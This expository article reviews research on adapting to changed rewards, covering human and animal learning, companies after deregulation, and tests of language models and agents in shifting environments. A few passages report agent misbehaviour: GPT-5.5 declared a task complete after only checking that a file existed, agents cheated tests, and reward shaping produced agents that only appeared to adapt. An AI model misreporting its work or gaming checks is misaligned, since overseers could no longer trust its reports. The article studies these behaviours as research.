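| Trials since A got worse | A's success rate over its whole history | A's expected success rate over the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
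| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 70% | 20% |
| 25 | 60% | 20% |
| 50 | 50% | 20% |

A person who relies on the whole history will prefer A for another 50 trials, losing an average of 0.3 successes per trial, or 15 in all. The last ten trials show the change much sooner, although they are noisier. A dashboard that shows engineers a system's success rate since launch is similarly slow to reflect a change.

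Konstantinidis and colleagues tested whether the direction of change matters. They had 525 people choose 100 times between a button that always gave 250 points and a risky one that gave either 500 or nothing. In two of the three versions, the risky button's chance of paying out changed by one percentage point per trial, rising from 1% to 100% in one and falling from 100% to 1% in the other. In both, the risky button was the better choice for about half the trials.

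People chose the risky button 55% of the time when its chance of paying out was falling and only 35% of the time when it was rising. When the chance was falling, they chose the button roughly in line with it, but when it was rising, they kept choosing the safe button well after the risky one had become better. Showing them what the other button would have paid didn't remove this difference.

People were slower to take up an option that had improved than to leave one that had got worse. The safe button kept paying its 250 points, so people had no sign of a problem with it. Simple learning systems struggle in this situation mainly because they get no data on the rewards of options they neglect. These results suggest that people can be slow to switch even when they have that data, and that giving a team data on the alternatives may not be enough to make it switch.

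Konstantinidis and colleagues also fitted three models of memory and learning to each participant's choices. In all three, people who relied more on recent experience adapted better, whether the risky option was improving or getting worse.

### Why occasional rewards keep a behaviour going

Behaviour that earned a reward only some of the time usually lasts longer after the rewards stop than behaviour that earned one every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where extinction means the fading of a behaviour that no longer earns a reward. For example, a person will soon stop putting coins into a broken drinks machine but may keep playing a broken slot machine for a long time.

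The simple update rule predicts the opposite, that a learner will persist longer with an action that has been more reliable. Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 gives up on an action when its estimate of the action's success rate falls below 0.1. If the action used to succeed every time, the estimate starts at 1 and falls below 0.1 after 22 failures in a row. If it used to succeed half the time, the estimate starts at about 0.5 and takes only 16 failures.

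The usual explanation is that the end of occasional rewards is harder to detect. If a drinks machine has always worked, its first failure is strong evidence of a fault, but a slot machine often pays nothing even when it is working. The table shows how many failures in a row are needed before the chance of such a run under the old conditions falls below 1%.

| Old success rate | Failures needed |
|---|---|
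| 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 20% | 21 |

On this account, persistence after occasional rewards is partly reasonable. If an action works 20% of the time, three attempts in a row have a 51% chance of all failing, so someone who gave up after three failures would often abandon an action that still worked as well as before.

Another explanation is that occasional rewards teach persistence directly. A slot machine player has often won shortly after losing, so a loss becomes a signal to continue. A statistical test for a change would help if the learner's difficulty is detecting it, but a learner that treats failure as a reason to continue may not stop at once even when given a clear signal that conditions have changed. A language-model agent that earned its reward in training by retrying failed commands could acquire a similar habit, though this is an analogy, not a finding.

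Animals may also learn less from a missing reward than from a reward. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that trained rats to sort sounds and pigeons to sort shades of grey. In both species, preferences shifted in response to rewards the animals received, but not to rewards they missed. A learner of this kind would abandon an unrewarded behaviour only as its memory of old rewards faded or as another action began to bring rewards. The experiments did not test this prediction, because the rewards never stopped altogether.

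### Successful companies after deregulation

Companies can also persist with a strategy after its payoff has fallen. Until 1978, a federal agency controlled which routes American airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. Congress relaxed similar controls on trucking in 1980. Companies whose strategies suited protected routes and fixed prices then had to compete in an open market.

*The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) studied airlines and trucking companies over ten years. The more successful a company had been before its industry changed, the more it kept to its old strategy afterwards. Greater persistence predicted a decline in performance.

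Audia and colleagues found the same pattern in a laboratory study, in which participants ran a simulated company whose market conditions changed radically. Participants with more past success were more satisfied with their results and more confident in their strategy and their own ability. They also set higher goals and asked critics for less information. The researchers attribute the harmful persistence to these effects of success.

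Success can slow adaptation by reducing the evidence people collect, whatever their learning rate. This can happen even though the partial reinforcement effect suggests that a company that has always succeeded should notice failure easily. Profits usually fall gradually and vary with fuel prices and the economy, so there may be no single failure that clearly marks the change. A company with large reserves can also survive poor results for longer. And if its managers stop consulting critics, they receive less of the evidence that would reveal the change.

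The cost of switching could also explain what happened to the airlines and truckers. Changing strategy may require new aircraft, depots or labour agreements, and a successful company may have invested more in its existing ones. If a change costs $60 million and brings in an extra $10 million a year, it pays off only if the new conditions last more than six years. So a company whose profits decline after it stays put may still have made the more profitable choice.

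Chance could also explain part of the decline. Some companies with outstanding results had good luck as well as a good strategy, and luck tends not to last. Their performance would probably fall back towards the average even if they responded well to deregulation.

The laboratory study suggests that these explanations are incomplete, because its participants had no real fleets or contracts to protect. Overconfidence and real switching costs probably both contributed in the two industries, but the study can't show how much each did. The simulation also compresses years of decisions into a short session and leaves out most of a large company's internal politics.

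The finding about critics may be the most relevant one for a team that runs a learning system. Tests, audits and calls to dissatisfied users are the sources most likely to reveal a change that the reward doesn't capture, but a year of good results can tempt the team to cut back on them.

### What people can do besides repeating what worked

People can often recognise that a rule has changed without relearning the value of each option. When one of two options is reliably rewarded and the options then swap roles at an unpredictable time, people typically make one error before switching, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. Pigeons make more errors. If the swap always comes halfway through a session, people begin to anticipate it.

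A simple learner that doesn't explore could stay with the old option forever, because its estimate for that option would never fall below its estimate of 0 for the other. A person can infer from one failure that the other option is now the right one, because they know that exactly one of the two gives a reward. The person's advantage comes mostly from this knowledge, which would mislead them if both options had stopped giving rewards.

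People can also reuse what they learned under earlier conditions. In the casino experiments, participants returned to the learning rate that suited each casino as soon as they saw that casino again. *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory* reports that people rely more on memories of single events when they are uncertain about values they have learned gradually. This could help just after a change, when a running average is least reliable but one remembered event may still be informative. A neural network with a separate module for each condition can also reuse earlier learning, to a limited extent.

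Finally, people can learn about a change from others before they experience it. In the experiment with tones, a single sentence on a screen affected how people learned. An update from reward alone cannot use such a sentence, although a language model can read one in its input. The benefit depends on whether the information is true, and false information did harm in that experiment. Participants correctly judged whether the information had been true or false in 87% of the prediction blocks, but they made this judgment at the end of each block, after they had made their choices.

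Konstantinidis and colleagues describe an experiment by Lejarraga and colleagues in which groups made better choices than the average individual while payoffs were stable, but adapted less well after a sudden change. The proposed reason is that a group's members together remember more of the past, which helps only while past payoffs predict future ones. A group might do better after a change if it gave extra weight to members with recent experience of the new conditions, though the experiment didn't test this.

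## Testing language models on simple choice tasks

Researchers can give language models the same choice tasks that psychologists give people. The model's weights stay fixed, so these tasks test in-context adaptation. In each round, the prompt describes the options and lists the model's earlier choices and their results, and the model replies with its next choice. The researchers then add that choice and its result to the list for the next round. Each run starts with an empty list.

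Some researchers also fit the simple update rule to a model's choices, as they do with people's. A fitted learning rate of 0.1 means that the choices resemble those of a learner with that rate. It doesn't show that the model keeps an estimate of each payoff. It is also unrelated to the learning rate that developers use to train the model's weights.

### Sticking with one option

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek. The prompt cast the model as a space explorer who visits Planet X or Planet Y each round to look for gold. The model had to answer with a single letter and saw the result only for the planet it chose. In one version of the task, each planet paid out 25% of the time. In the other, X paid out 75% of the time and Y 25%.

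Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trials. The researchers also varied how randomly the models chose their output, and the table shows results for the least random setting, a temperature of zero.

| | DeepSeek | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs: switches after a loss | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Equal payoffs: runs with at least 80% of choices on one planet | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Unequal payoffs: switches after a loss | 2% | 1% | 10% |
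| Unequal payoffs: choices of the better planet | 95% | 98% | 96% |

The models almost always started with X, and after an early success there, they often kept choosing it for the rest of the run. People in an earlier experiment with equal payoffs divided their choices much more evenly.

With these payoffs, a model loses little or nothing by sticking to one planet. If both planets yield gold equally often, switching gains nothing. If X yields gold 75% of the time, the best policy is never to leave it, and in that case, under the strict setting, GPT-4.1 found gold in 73 of 100 trials and Gemini in 74. Because the payoffs never changed, the experiment shows that the models tend to repeat a choice, not that they fail to adapt.

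The equal-payoff version still gives a rough idea of how much this disposition could delay a model's response to a change, because the models rarely left a planet that failed 75% of the time. If an option's success rate dropped from 75% to 25% and a model switched after 3% of losses, it would take 1/(0.75 × 0.03), or about 44 rounds, to leave the option on average. If it switched after 9% of losses, it would take about 15 rounds. The real delay could be longer or shorter, because the prompt would also contain a record of the option's earlier success.

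The fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal payoffs and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones. These estimates are less reliable than the switching rates. The fitted rule is softmax, in which the chance of choosing a planet is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the planet's estimated payoff. A higher β means less exploration. Wang and colleagues capped β at 5, and nearly all the fitted β values reached the cap.

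A β of 5 can't account for such persistence. If a model has only visited a planet that pays 25% of the time, its two estimates are about 0.25 and 0, and the formula gives the model a 78% chance of staying. The actual models stayed after at least 91% of losses. The rule may be missing a tendency to repeat the last choice. Leaving this out could distort the estimated learning rate, as Fang and colleagues found in human data. Wang and colleagues interpret the values at the cap as real determinism, but they also suggest testing a rule that includes this tendency.

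Raising the temperature mostly made choices more erratic. At the most random setting, Gemini switched after 51% of losses but also after 32% of wins, and its successes fell from 74 to 50 per 100 trials. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, which could explain at most about two of the lost successes. Most of the drop must have come from switching away from the better planet. DeepSeek stayed rigid even at this setting, repeating its choice after about 85% of losses when payoffs were equal.

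### Following the latest result

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found almost the opposite behaviour in GPT-4o mini and Gemini-1.5 Flash. The models and 110 people made 100 choices between two options in one of four tasks, and saw what both options had paid after each choice. On average, the models chose the option that had paid more in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and prompt format, compared with 67% for people.

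Those averages overstate the difference from Wang and colleagues' results. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while B gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. B therefore did better in 90% of rounds, so a player who always chose B would also have chosen the option that did better in the previous round about 90% of the time.

Another task separates the two kinds of behaviour better. In every round, either A gave 6 points or B gave 9, with equal odds, so the latest result didn't help predict the next one. The models still chose the latest winner in 87% to 100% of rounds, compared with 58% for people. Always choosing the latest winner scores an average of 3.75 points per round, while always choosing B scores 4.5.

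Large losses also affected the models' choices only briefly. The models mostly avoided B right after it lost 10 points, but one round later they had almost stopped reacting. People reacted for longer. The loss's influence on their choices was weakest about three rounds later, then grew over roughly the next ten.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Prompt format is probably not the main reason. Horowitz and Plonsky compared an ordinary chat, where the history is in earlier messages, with a prompt that lists the full history every time. Wang and colleagues used a similar list, but Horowitz and Plonsky's models still followed the latest winner in 82% to 84% of choices when given the list.

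However, the format can strongly affect a model's choices in a particular task. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B lost 1 point 90% of the time and gained 10 points otherwise. GPT-4o mini's choices fitted win-stay, lose-shift 92% of the time in the chat format and 44% with the list. Because neither option usually gained points, the model switched options in most rounds in the chat format.

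Feedback on the unchosen option is a more plausible explanation. If the prompt shows both payoffs, the model can usually see which option did better in the latest round. In the planet task, a loss shows only that the chosen planet gave no reward, and the other may have given none either. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on a task with feedback only on the chosen option, and most still tended to switch after a loss.

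Failures in that task were also more informative, because one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, whereas the equal-payoff planets each paid out 25% of the time. Differences between models may also contribute, since Wang and colleagues tested none of the models that Horowitz and Plonsky did. None of these experiments varied the feedback while keeping the model and payoffs the same, so the cause remains unknown. A team can't assume that its own model will stick with failing choices or switch too readily without testing it on the prompts and feedback it will actually receive.

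### When the payoffs reverse

*Reflection-Bench* swapped the success rates of the 80% and 20% options without notice after 20 trials. The models tested included o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer. The five models that scored below 50 out of 100 kept choosing the option that had been better before the swap, while those that scored above 60 adapted.

The scores are a poor measure of adaptation. They compare each option's share of recent choices with its success rate, so choosing the better option 80% of the time scores higher than always choosing it. The scores therefore favour win-stay, lose-shift, which chooses the better option at that rate, over steadier strategies that win more often. The researchers also ran most tests only twice per setting.

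In a separate test, one option was always rewarded and the other never was, and they swapped every two trials. A player who spotted the pattern could win almost every time. Win-stay, lose-shift reacts only to the last result. That was enough to recover from a single reversal, but here it wins only half the time, no better than chance, because it can't anticipate the swaps, and each one comes just after it has found the right option. None of the 16 models recognised the pattern over 20 swaps.

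Training a model on human choices doesn't necessarily make it better at handling reversals. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained further on human data from 160 psychology experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) gave Centaur two options with success rates of 80% and 20%, which swapped at trial 50. In one test, Centaur predicted another player's next choice from a record of earlier ones. In the other, it made its own choices and received their results.

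Centaur predicted better than the original Llama model but adapted less well when it made its own choices. In some runs it chose the same option to the end, and in others it split its choices almost evenly, as if at random. The original model's choices came closer to a normal reversal.

A model can predict a player's choices well and still adapt poorly when it plays for itself. Suppose a player chooses A for 55 trials and then B for 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the same model plays for itself, it never switches. The switch from A to B is the choice that matters for adaptation, but failing to predict it barely lowers the model's average score.

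This comparison used a simulated learner with a learning rate of 0.5, so it doesn't directly show how far Centaur differs from people after a reversal. Namazova and colleagues did use human data for a card-sorting task that wasn't part of Centaur's training. Centaur made substantially more errors than people on that task, both by keeping to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. In *Reflection-Bench*, it did no better than the model it was built on.

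### Beating people while repeating old rules

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. The player has to work out the rule from feedback, and the rule changes without notice. Psychologists count errors that follow an outdated rule as perseverative.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave a 64-round version to 120 people and five models. The rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all made more correct matches than people, by 0.4 to 1.2 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. The four models that beat people made more perseverative errors than other errors, although the difference was tiny for GPT-4o. People and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer perseverative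 errors than other errors.

These results are compatible because even a perfect player makes perseverative errors. A player can't know that the rule has changed until the old rule fails, so each change causes at least one such error. The player then has two rules left to try and picks the wrong one half the time. At the start of the game, finding the first rule takes one wrong guess on average. If no card matches under two rules at once, a 64-round game allows about six changes. The table compares a perfect player's result with that of an invented person.

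| | Correct answers | Perseverative errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal player, on average | 54 | 6 | 4 |
| Invented person | 42 | 8 | 14 |

Perseverative errors make up 60% of the ideal player's mistakes and only 36% of the person's, but the ideal player makes fewer errors of both kinds. A high share can therefore mean that a player makes almost no random errors. The models' results fit this explanation fairly well. The best scorer, o4-mini, leaned most strongly towards perseverative errors, while DeepSeek-R1, the weakest of the five, leaned towards random errors. Counting only repeats of the old rule after its first failure, as in the help desk example, would test rigidity better.

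The instructions may also have helped the models. They told players that the rule would change periodically and that, after an error message, "it's time to adjust your rule", which is close to the ideal strategy. People saw the same text, but each model's prompt also contained a complete record of past rounds, including the reasons the model had given for its choices.

*Reflection-Bench* found language models much more rigid in a similar test, where the rule changed every 12 trials regardless of how the player was doing. An ideal player would get about 88% right after a change.

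| Trials | Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Shape | 80% |
| 13–24 | Colour | 44% |
| 25–36 | Number | 26% |
| 37–48 | Shape | 76% |
| 49–60 | Colour | 47% |
| 61–72 | Number | 45% |

The models tended to go back to sorting by shape regardless of the current rule. At first, their accuracy on the number rule was about what they would get by choosing randomly among the four cards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which easily beat people in the other experiment, tied for the best overall score with 81%, but it too did markedly worse under the third rule.

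The schedules could explain part of the difference. In the version by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a player who never works out the current rule faces no further rule changes, whereas in *Reflection-Bench* the rule keeps changing. The prompts also differed, and these results don't show how much each factor contributed.

### Newer reasoning models

Recent models are better at card sorting than earlier ones, at least in text. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. More of them reached the human range on card sorting than on tests of abstract reasoning or spatial memory, though that range came from only 11 people. When the cards were images, weaker models often found the right rule but then stopped following it or returned to one that feedback had already ruled out.

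*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a reversal task with made-up words. The player answers "left" or "right" to each word, and correct answers earn $25 or $5. At unannounced moments, the correct answer for every word reverses. A player who has memorised each answer must relearn them one by one, but a player who understands the structure can correct all of them after one failure.

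In both tasks, a correct answer always succeeds, so one failure is strong evidence of a change, but real feedback is rarely so clear. No published test from 2026 appears to have given current reasoning models two options with noisy rewards and reversed the payoffs without notice. The results for GPT-4.1 and its contemporaries may therefore be out of date, but no direct evidence shows that newer models have overcome the problem.

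*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning with noisy evidence, though nothing changes within a game. Players had four buttons, one of which lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. They tried buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, then named the one they thought was different. This let the researchers measure how well players chose what to test separately from how well they used the results.

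People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both succeeded in about 61% of games, compared with 68% for an ideal player. In eight models, longer reasoning reduced the loss from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from poor choices of what to test by only 3.0. Several models used evidence at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing what to test. Button choices earned no reward until the final answer, so a preference for immediate reward can't explain this weakness. A model with the same weakness in a live system might respond sensibly to evidence of a change but be slow to collect it.

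*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) is the closest test of a recent model under changing conditions. It adapts card sorting to agents with simulated software tools. Ye gave agents three groups of equivalent scheduling tools, only one of which was reliable at a time. The reliable group changed without warning during a 90-turn session. At turn 40, Ye split each run into three versions, in which the reliable group stayed the same, changed back to one that had been reliable before, or changed to one that had not been reliable before. The table shows the share of the next 25 turns in which the agent completed the task.

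| Model | No change | Back to an earlier group | To a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model did worst when a new group of tools became reliable. GPT-5.5 did best in this case, mainly because it kept calling several groups at once. After the change, only 25% of its calls went to the reliable tools, but one successful call was enough to complete a turn. Calling several groups at once is sensible when extra calls are free and have no side effects, but otherwise it can waste money or make unwanted changes.

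Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye measured the effect by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, so a score of 1 means the agent called no other group. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek, but only from 0.25 to 0.32 for Gemini and from 0.13 to 0.15 for MiMo. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently follow a better strategy than the one they used by default.

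The added instruction is a form of win-stay, lose-shift, so it suits tools that work reliably until they stop. If good tools also fail now and then, such as when a server is busy, an instruction to switch after two or three failures in a row would be safer.

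## Testing language-model agents in changed working environments

Two-option and card-sorting tasks test whether a model abandons a choice that is no longer rewarded, but the prompt lists every alternative. An agent that works in a computer terminal, typing commands to edit files and run programs, has to come up with its own alternatives. Its usual method also relies on assumptions that are not in the task instructions, such as having permission to save files in a certain folder. A software update can break one of these assumptions without changing the task, and a realistic test of adaptation should do the same.

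### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, present AGNI, an automated method for building such tests. It has four steps:

1. An agent attempts a task eight times. If it succeeds at least once, a language model lists the assumptions that its attempts relied on.
2. The language model proposes changes to the environment that would each break one assumption. A change may affect what the agent sees, which tools and permissions it has, or how programs respond.
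3. The model builds the changed environment and writes a new solution for it. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution passes the task's automatic tests and the old one fails.
4. The agent attempts the altered task eight times, with no hint that anything is different. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds, every success involves a genuine change of method, and no attempt tries to cheat the tests.

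The old solution has to fail so that an agent can't pass by carrying on as before. The new one also has to pass, to rule out the possibility that agents fail only because the task has become impossible. GPT-5.5 served as both the agent and the language model in all four steps.

In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background. Agents usually do this with nohup, a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. In the altered environment, nohup fails to launch the server, but starting it directly still works. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, dropped nohup and completed the task. In another, it kept trying launch commands that used nohup and never got the server running.

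Singh and colleagues compare three success rates: P_base on the original task, P_novel on the altered task, and P_disc on the altered task when the instructions disclose the change. The disclosure describes what is different but not how to respond. They define

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

If an agent solves 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the altered ones, and 71% of the altered ones after disclosure, its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points, and its recovery fraction is 70%. A high recovery fraction suggests the agent mostly struggles to find out what changed, so its operators could avoid much of the loss by giving it notes on each software update. An agent with a low fraction seems to struggle to work around even the changes it knows about.

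### What seven models lost

Singh and colleagues ran seven models five times on each of 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections. The table shows success rates before and after the change.

| Collection | Pairs | Average of seven models | GPT-5.5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% → 53.4% | 97.0% → 74.5% | 78.6% → 29.4% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% → 37.6% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 52.7% → 17.6% |
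| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% → 39.8% | 88.8% → 79.7% | 28.0% → 13.3% |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in every collection. The size of the drop alone can make a weak model look adaptable, because a model that solves few of the original tasks has few successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-OSS-120B's drop of 14.7 points was not far above GPT-5.5's 9.1, but GPT-OSS-120B lost more than half of its successes, while GPT-5.5 lost only about a tenth.

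A high score on the original tasks didn't guarantee a high score on the altered ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change (94.5% to 89.4%) but lower after it (61.9% to 74.2%). A team choosing between them on an ordinary benchmark would have picked the less adaptable model.

Singh and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once both before and after the change, which favours GPT-5.5. Suppose models A and B can each solve 60 of 100 altered tasks, with 36 solved by both. If the testers keep only the 60 tasks that A can solve, A scores 100% and B scores 60%, although they are equally capable. AGNI's filter is less strict because it requires only one success in eight attempts, so a task that GPT-5.5 solves 10% of the time has a 57% chance of passing. But the filter does remove changes that make a task impossible for GPT-5.5,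 which raises its score and probably makes adaptation look easier than it is. Comparisons among the other six models are fairer.

The changes could also have put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, because they target assumptions it made in its own runs. The effect was probably small, since the other models used the changed part of the environment too, in at least 90.7% of their runs.

The average falls don't predict how much a typical software update would reduce performance, because Singh and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a range of difficulty and realism, not to match how often each kind of change happens. GPT-5.5 judged the realism and rated 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for plausibility.

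### Where the runs went wrong

On the Endless Terminals tasks, disclosing the change recovered an average of 71.7% of the adaptation gap, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. However, disclosure both saves an agent from having to detect the change and lets it plan around the change from the start, without using some of its 32 turns on a method that won't work. The average therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from failing to notice the change.

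To find out, Singh and colleagues had a GPT-5.5-based judge label each step of the runs. The judge recorded whether the agent had recognised something unexpected, diagnosed the cause, and changed its method successfully. Combining the published rates gives this approximate breakdown for two models:

| How far the run got | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised nothing unexpected | 19% | 20% |
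| Recognised a problem but not its cause | 2% | 25% |
| Found the cause but failed the task | 3% | 22% |
| Found the cause and completed the task | 75% | 34% |

The two models recognised problems equally often. Grok-4.20 still failed many runs after recognising a problem, because it didn't find the cause or couldn't act on it. GPT-5.5 nearly always succeeded once it had recognised a problem, so most of its failures came from changes it didn't recognise.

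In one test, GPT-5.5 had to build a login service in Java. A hidden setting overrode the database configuration, so the program built without errors but crashed when launched. In one run, GPT-5.5 launched the finished program, read the error and fixed the configuration. In another, it checked only that the program file existed and declared the task complete. Tests of strong agents should therefore include changes that produce an error message only if the agent checks its work.

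Weaker models also repeated failed methods more often. The judge counted a retry when an agent reused a failed method or a trivial variant of it.

| Model | Runs with at least one retry | Chance that a retry led straight to another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.7% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1% | 6% |

The second column is the better measure of perseveration, because a single retry may be a sensible check for a temporary fault. Kimi-2.6 retried slightly more often than GPT-5.4-mini but almost always stopped after one retry, while GPT-5.4-mini retried again half the time.

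Some agents gave up instead. Mistral-Large-3 ended 31% of its runs immediately after a failed or incomplete step, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5.

Both models completed the task more often when they diagnosed the cause before changing their method. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 64% of the time when it changed method after a diagnosis, compared with 22% without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. This doesn't prove that diagnosis caused the difference, since environment changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to work around. The judge also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels.

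More reasoning before each action helped some models. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2% to 35.3%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and dropped to 70.8% at high effort.

### Training on altered environments

Ordinary training can improve an agent while widening its adaptation gap. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. They kept the number of training tasks at 8,000 but varied how many were altered. The table shows success on Endless Terminals tasks not used in training.

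| Training tasks | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| 8,000 original | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| 4,000 original, plus altered versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| 4,000 original, plus altered versions of the same 4,000 | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |

Replacing half the original training tasks with altered ones more than doubled success on altered tasks, with little or no loss on the original ones. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model improved from 24.6% to 35.5% on altered tasks. The same AGNI process produced the changes for both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning the kinds of change AGNI tends to make. On altered TB-Lite tasks, which came from a different collection, the 8-billion-parameter model improved only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

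A method called ECHO, which also trains the agent to predict the terminal's output, raised success on altered tasks to 26.3% using only original tasks for training. It raised success on original tasks even more, to 68.7%, leaving a gap of 42.4 points.

Singh and colleagues also had the agent label the purpose of each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. When they used these labels in training with paired original and altered tasks, success on altered tasks rose from 29.5% to 37.9%.

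Adding rewards for behaviour that resembles adaptation was much less successful, and showed that an agent can learn such behaviour without adapting any better. One version gave extra reward for trying new fixes after a failure that the agent had labelled as diagnosed. The agent then diagnosed or revised soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but its commands also failed more often, and success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. Another version rewarded the agent for recovering from errors and checking its final result. The agent checked far more often, but it completed only slightly more altered tasks and almost never used the command that declares a task finished.

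### Hidden rules that change without notice

A broken command often produces an error message, but many changes show up only as worse results. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this harder situation. The agent makes a series of decisions in a simulated workplace, such as how strongly to intervene when a factory order may be late. Each case lists eight measurements, and a hidden rule uses three of them to set the payoff of each of four possible actions.

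Each episode has 12 batches of eight cases. After batch 5, 6 or 7, the rule changes without notice. A new measurement replaces one of the three that mattered, and one of the other two starts to have the opposite effect.

Before each batch of real cases, the agent can run probes, which are test cases it designs itself. Each probe shows what all four actions would have earned. Once the agent has decided a batch, the case details disappear from its input and only its rewards remain. The agent can therefore see its rewards fall, but has to use probes to work out why.

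Wang and colleagues measure success by calibrated accuracy:

CA = (p − b)/(1 − b)

In each case, the worst action counts as 0 and the best as 1. An agent's calibrated accuracy is (p − b)/(1 − b), where p is its average on this scale and b is the average from choosing at random. Random choice therefore scores 0% on average, and always choosing the best action scores 100%. If b is 0.4 and an agent averages 0.76, its calibrated accuracy is 0.36/0.6, or 60%.

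Gemini 3.8 Flash came first of eight models with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9%. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 8.1%. Six models had clearly learned something before the rule changed, and their accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch afterwards. In the last two batches, these models were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier accuracy. Episodes ended five to seven batches after the change, so the results don't show whether the agents would have recovered fully with more time.

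The researchers then varied one condition at a time. They removed the rule change, kept the details of past cases in the agent's input, or forced the agent to probe before every batch. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Standard test | No rule change | Past cases kept | Forced probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 53.3% |
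| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 33.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 51.5% | 32.3% |

For the six models in the main comparison, removing the change raised calibrated accuracy by an average of 6.2 points, and keeping past cases raised it by 9.4. Including a seventh model changes these averages to 5.3 and 10.3. These extra tests did not include Gemini 3.8 Flash, the top scorer.

Most models therefore made good use of evidence they received without probing. Qwen3.8-27B was the exception, scoring 3.9 points lower when past cases stayed in its input. It also almost stopped repeating its earlier probes, so it may have relied on old cases that no longer matched the rule.

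GPT-6 Sol's accuracy also dropped when the rule changed, but the model gained almost nothing from a stable rule. One possible reason is that it explored less when nothing changed, running 57 different probes per episode instead of 99.

Forcing agents to probe didn't reliably help. GPT-6 Luna ran three times as many different probes, but its accuracy fell by 2.8 points, and GPT-6 Sol's fell by 7.9 points. In the standard test, models that chose to run more probes usually scored higher, but this may only mean that better models explore more. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents chose uninformative probes, although they didn't measure probe quality directly.

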